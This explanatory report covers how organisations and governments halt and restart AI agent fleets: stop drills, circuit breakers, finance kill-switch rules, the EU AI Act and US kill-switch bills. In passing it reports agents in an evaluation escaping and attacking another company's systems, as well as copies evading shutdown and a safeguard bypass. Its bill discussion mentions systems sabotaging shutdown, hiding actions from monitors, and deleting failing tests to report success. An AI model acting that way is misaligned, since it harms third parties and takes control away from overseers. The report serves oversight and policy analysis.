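Releasing the stop and restarting work in one step would be hazardous for the payments fleet. After a two-hour halt, about 12,000 payments would be waiting, and all 200 copies would begin on them at once. Staff may already have paid some of the urgent invoices by hand. The company should therefore cancel every approval given before the halt, put each waiting payment through the checks again, and limit how fast the agents work through the backlog.

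Whoever lifts the halt first needs evidence that the company understands what caused the fault. If engineers can reproduce the fault on a test copy and see it disappear after they apply the repair, that is much better evidence than an absence of errors during the halt, which isn't enough. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July 2026, agents soon reached the internet again.

Finding such evidence can take a long time. Cruise searched old driving data and ran simulations to learn when its cars might repeat the error. This took about three weeks, partly because the circumstances were so rare. Cruise then reported that, with its new software, the car in the 2 October collision would have stayed where it was. That showed the company had dealt with the known case, but the software might still respond wrongly to other collisions.

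Someone under pressure to resume work shouldn't approve the restart. A payments manager with 12,000 unpaid invoices has a strong incentive to believe the repair worked. Gulf News recommends deciding before any incident who can approve a restart, because technical teams know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk teams know what an interruption may affect. An approver from the risk team could ask to see the failed test and the successful one, and refuse if the only evidence is that errors have stopped.

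Sometimes someone outside the company must approve the restart. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise didn't tell the department the day after the crash that the car had dragged the woman. An operator seeking to restart has to persuade people who may no longer trust its evidence. In January 2026, the state's Public Utilities Commission asked companies whether its staff should be able to reinstate some suspended permits once a company had regained its motor vehicle permit and shown how it resolved the problem. Waymo supported the idea, which would also let it restart sooner after a suspension.

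Work can then restart in stages, with limits loosened at each stage only after results have stayed clearly better than those that tripped the brake. Cruise installed its new software in cars with human supervisors and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they resumed service. Waymo resumed service the day after the power cut, except in areas still without electricity. Baidu's taxis returned to three Wuhan districts after about four months, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The payments company could start with five copies and a $1,000 limit, and add copies as results come in.

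### What a few successful trials prove

Programmers often automate the return to work with a software circuit breaker that has three states. The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the switch is closed. In the closed state, requests pass through normally while the software counts failures. If there are too many failures, the breaker opens and immediately rejects each new request. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes again, and if one fails, it reopens.

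This works well for the problem it usually handles, a server that is down or overloaded. If half of all requests are failing, five trials in a row will all succeed only about 3% of the time. In general, if a fault affects a share p of requests independently, the chance that n trials reveal nothing is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

Five trials will miss a fault that affects one payment in 100 about 95% of the time. They will miss one that affects one payment in 1,000 about 99.5% of the time, so the breaker would almost always close with the fault still there. Reducing the chance of missing the rarer fault to 5% would take about 3,000 trials. Five copies make about 150 payments an hour between them, so they would need about 20 hours.

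The company can find out sooner whether the fault remains by choosing which payments to test. Suppose the fault affects only one payment in 1,000 overall but 30% of payments to suppliers who have recently changed banks. If the fault were still present, 20 trial payments to those suppliers would all succeed less than 0.1% of the time. But the company needs to know something about the cause to choose these trials, and a timer doesn't provide that information.

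The breaker may also count a bad result as a success. When an agent pays an attacker's account, the bank reports that the payment went through. The company must therefore check the payments fleet's trial payments against confirmed account numbers before it closes the breaker. Some faults appear only when all 200 copies compete for the same records. A trial with a few copies can't reveal these, so the company should watch for them as the fleet grows back to full size.

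### Testing a brake without causing harm

A company can test much of a brake without interrupting real work. It can run the trigger in a recording mode, where the software records each time it would have tripped but stops nothing. After a few months, the record gives an estimate of the false-trip rate. If the brake trips only when two of its three detectors go off, engineers can set them off one at a time during normal work, as long as no other detector goes off during the test.

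Homeland Security News Wire describes a "stand-down drill" that tests whether agents stop when told to, which recording mode can't show. An organisation orders the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything. The News Wire recommends testing agents while they work as a team, and giving them no access to real systems until they pass.

Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a stop test for broadband providers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued update to an account. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, any tasks passed to other agents ended, and the logs recorded it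 all.

The payments company could run this drill against a simulated bank. The testers should time the stop from when they introduce the simulated danger to the last payment the bank receives. Suppose the control panel shows all 200 copies halted after 12 seconds, but four minutes later the bank receives a payment from a sub-agent with its own credential. The stop took at least four minutes, and the testers have found a route that the panel doesn't cover.

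The drill should also test recovery. The testers could leave 40 payments half finished and record how many of them the staff find, how long this takes, and whether any supplier gets paid twice after the restart. Staff should practise the restart with the usual approver absent, since a real halt may come at night. Once the simulated drill works, the company can halt a few live copies of the agent at a quiet hour to see whether the real bank and credentials behave the same way.

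A few successful drills, like a few trial requests, prove less than they seem to. A stop mechanism that fails one time in four would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time, and ten quarterly drills would take two and a half years. Testers can learn more by varying the drills, for example by cutting the management network during one and hiding an unlisted copy of an agent in another.

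Few organisations, if any, seem to have published the results of a shutdown drill for AI agents. ITPro reports that the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming figures, and the survey doesn't show how well the tested shutdowns worked.

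San Francisco had a warning about driverless taxis six months before the power cut. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. SFMTA now wants California to require companies to write emergency plans and test them with city agencies, in tabletop exercises and also on the road if a city asks. Philip Koopman told Cyprus Mail that regulators should also demand proof that the fleets could cope with an earthquake.

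## Who must have a stop and who may order one

Regulators can demand that kind of proof only if a law lets them. Such a law has to settle who must be able to stop a system, who may order a stop, and who pays if the stop was a mistake. A company may be required to install a switch that no official can order it to use, or be ordered to shut down a system it has no way to stop. Finance has had binding rules on stopping automated systems for years, but most rules for AI agents in general were still proposals in December 2026.

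### Duties already in force in finance

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. A broker must block orders that would take it or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The credit and capital limits apply to totals, so checking each order separately isn't enough. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule doesn't expressly require a single command that halts everything. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital.

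The European Union requires something close to a system-wide kill switch for algorithmic trading. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

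The duty in Article 12 is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only unfilled orders. Other articles deal with blocking new ones. Cancelling unfilled orders would have done little to reduce Knight's losses, which came from orders that had already been filled.

Both sets of rules apply to trading by AI agents, because neither depends on what kind of software produced the order. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulatory body for brokers, warned that agents may act beyond what their users intended. It suggested that firms consider where a person must review an agent's work and how to restrict what the agent can do. This advice is about applying existing rules and adds no duty to install a stop.

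Public authorities can order stops in finance too. The SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days. It can also suspend all trading for up to 90 days, but only if the president lets the decision stand. In the EU, trading venues must be able to cancel a member's pending orders after a supervisor suspends that member.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The supplier must design the system so that its overseers can, where appropriate, bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this.

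The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Whether a fleet needs a stop button depends on what the fleet is used for. Dispatching emergency services is on the high-risk list, so the ambulance agents would need one. Paying a company's invoices isn't on the list, although the payments agents would be far easier to stop safely. Article 14 also doesn't specify whether 200 copies of an agent are one system or 200, so a supplier might comply by providing a button for each copy, with no way to stop them all at once.

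Article 14 gives no official the power to stop a system. A different part of the Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a provider that refuses. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, so this power suits a dispute over compliance better than an emergency.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, would create a duty to have a stop and a federal power to order one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security would administer it through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

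The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product built on one, if the company offers the technology to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that offers its system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterward.

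A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as posing a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping the model from answering. It also covers companies that build products on another firm's model. These companies could cut off their own customers but couldn't stop the model itself.

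*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors' press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists the ability to throttle a system among the bill's requirements. But the bill's text only requires the homeland security secretary to consider a graded framework when writing the rules. The possible measures are slowing the model or limiting its users and computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

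These measures work differently from a company's own operating states. If a provider slowed a model to a tenth of its speed, the payments agents would keep paying false accounts, only more slowly. Disabling a capability, such as the use of outside tools, is closer to read-only mode, but it would affect every customer of the model.

The emergency power begins once the secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such an incident could occur when a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down or hides its actions from a monitor. It could also be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The last type is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

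The secretary could then order any of the four required actions, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has acted. The department would have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out, the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.

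This trigger is too narrow in one way. An incident must already have happened, so strong evidence that one is coming wouldn't be enough for an order. The trigger is also very broad, because the loss-of-control clause sets no minimum harm. A programming agent that deleted a failing test to report success might qualify. The secretary couldn't reasonably shut a model down for that, since an order has to be proportionate, but the clause would give the department a reason to intervene in many ordinary faults.

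A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the department had to respond. If the payments company had no other model to switch to, its agents would miss about a million payments that week. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it.

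Fines for breaking the law could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that takes in more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, or about $20 million a day, might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying a full shutdown. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress took over on 3 January.

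### The bill and the July incident

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, but the copy on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The bill's wording also fits the incident poorly.

The first difficulty is whether the bill covers OpenAI's internal research model, which was behind most of the July activity. The bill applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earns enough from it. If "such technology" means each model, an unreleased one falls outside the bill. If it means any system above the $100 million threshold, OpenAI's public products would bring in the whole company, including its internal models. CISA could settle this when it updates the definitions.

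The department couldn't settle the second difficulty, because the bill gives it no power to redefine a covered incident. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that OpenAI described the break-in as having occurred during an internal evaluation. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment and attacked another company's live systems. But OpenAI would have a good argument too, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but leaves "other structured testing" undefined. Congress could avoid the dispute by covering any test whose effects reach systems outside the company.

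Even a corrected bill might not have produced a faster stop. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If that period had started on 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence, the report would have been due on 4 August, by which time OpenAI had shut down the last known checkpoint. The duty to maintain a working stop might have helped more, since OpenAI seems to have had no single command for halting evaluations across the company.

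### Other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later, ITPro reports. Neither bill had become law by early December.

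The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to develop guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents, but it contains no power to order a shutdown. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), these would tell organisations how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidelines could help a company find unlisted copies before it needs to stop them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 September, and it too was not law in early December.

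Two broader proposals also include emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Because it covers development, it could apply to a model still in testing, which the Kill Switch Act might not. The SAFE AI Act, which existed only as an outline in late November, would let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that phrases like this are matters of judgement, and that published summaries don't specify what evidence would satisfy them. Stock-market trading, by comparison, halts at a publicly known threshold, a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

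The midterm elections improved such bills' chances but did not guarantee that they would become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so supporters would need a substantial number of Republicans. Trump prefers self-policing, and the accord he signed with technology executives in September relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

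### California's executive order

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to have a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The order also asked for proposals on outside evaluators and on reporting loss-of-control incidents. One idea, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, was for an independent organisation to check continually that each switch works.

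The agencies' November recommendations included giving the state power to order a shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The table compares the power with the federal bill, using details from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

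| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders a stop | The homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | State officials |
| When | After a covered incident | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| How severe | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
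| During a challenge | A request to reconsider doesn't suspend the order | The order stands unless a court suspends it |
| When it ends | Not specified | Once the imminent danger has passed |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |

California's version could prevent a disaster, and it specifies how an order ends. But officials would have to judge a danger that hasn't yet caused harm, so they would probably order more needless stops.

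The recommendations have no legal force, and in early December California had no such power. Legislators could start proposing bills on 7 December. If both proposals became law, a company might need two governments to agree before restarting a model.

As a customer, a state can also write a kill switch requirement into its own contracts without regulating anyone else's. On 23 September, Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the state's AI purchases and told officials to consider a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

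### Who answers for a wrongful stop

The Kill Switch Act provides no compensation. A company that won its appeal could run its model again, but the bill would not pay it for the lost days or pay customers whose work had stopped. Suing the federal government for damages would be difficult, because US law protects it from most claims over its officials' policy judgements. US courts have also generally refused to make stock exchanges pay damages for trading halts they order as regulators.

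Such protection exists because officials who fear a lawsuit may hesitate in an emergency. But it also means that the people who order a stop bear none of the losses it causes. Appeals and public reports put some pressure on them, but a compensation fund would also help the businesses harmed by a mistaken order.

A provider that stops a model on its own initiative is still bound by its customer contracts. Some contracts excuse an emergency shutdown, and others may not. The bill does not protect a provider that stops early in good faith. The provider might therefore have a reason to wait for a federal order, since contract law often excuses a party that obeys one.

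A company can also be sued for failing to stop its agents. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Companies would stop their agents too readily if they had to pay only for the harm the agents do, and would wait too long if they had to pay only for needless halts.

### The case for a government power

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argues in the sponsors' press release that no law guarantees that companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. A company that can stop a model might still choose not to, because it would lose revenue. The people at risk may have no contract with the company and no way to make it act. Hugging Face was in this position in July, when it couldn't stop the agents attacking it.

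Supporters also argue that the government has already taken models offline with a law that wasn't meant for the purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic, quoted in Roll Call, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and exploit security weaknesses. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

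A power designed for emergencies could have been more precise, for example by disabling only the model's hacking abilities. But the Kill Switch Act might not have provided that power, because getting around a safeguard isn't in itself a covered incident, and a model that does what a user asks isn't clearly pursuing an unintended goal. Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses both the June and the July cases, but its emergency power may not cover either.

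Some legislators favour a kill switch as an alternative to slowing AI development. Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, told a conference in October that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind China. He and Lieu both supported requiring a way to stop a system that goes rogue. In the sponsors' press release, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says he expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers in riskier markets.

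### Objections to it

Stopping a model also stops the services that depend on it. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if someone triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because many rely on the same few models and have less money for alternatives. In the Senate, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The federal bill's revenue threshold would exempt a doctor's practice, but the practice would still lose its software if the underlying model went offline. Moving users to an earlier version could reduce the disruption, if that version works with their software and doesn't have the same fault.

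This kind of law largely doesn't work on openly released models, because an order to the developer can't reach copies on other people's computers. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Under the bill, CISA must consider how companies release model weights when it updates the definitions, but that doesn't solve the problem. If officials stopped a hosted model, some users might switch to an open one that nobody can stop. The power to order a stop would still be useful while the most capable models run mainly on their developers' servers.

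A government could also misuse the power against a company it dislikes, or against that company's users. One of the four actions in the Kill Switch Act is suspending a user whom the secretary identifies as a risk, even if the risk is only a breach of the terms of service. After an incident, a secretary could try to have a critic's account suspended along with others. The bill requires orders to be proportionate, and a court could overturn one that wasn't. But the secretary who issued the order would hear the first appeal, the evidence a company submits would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the required report to Congress has no deadline. The SEC's power to suspend all trading is a better model, because a suspension needs the president's assent and lasts at most 90 days. An AI law could allow a fast first order but require a judge to confirm it within a few days and the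 government to justify every extension.

The procedure is also slow compared with the agents, because the secretary has to learn of the incident, consult two other officials and reach a decision before the company begins to act. A government order can't replace a company's own shutdown mechanism, and is useful mainly when a company refuses to use it. OpenAI didn't refuse in July, but it failed to recognise the danger for weeks and then struggled to find every running model. A federal order would have gone to the same staff, who would have had the same incomplete list of models.
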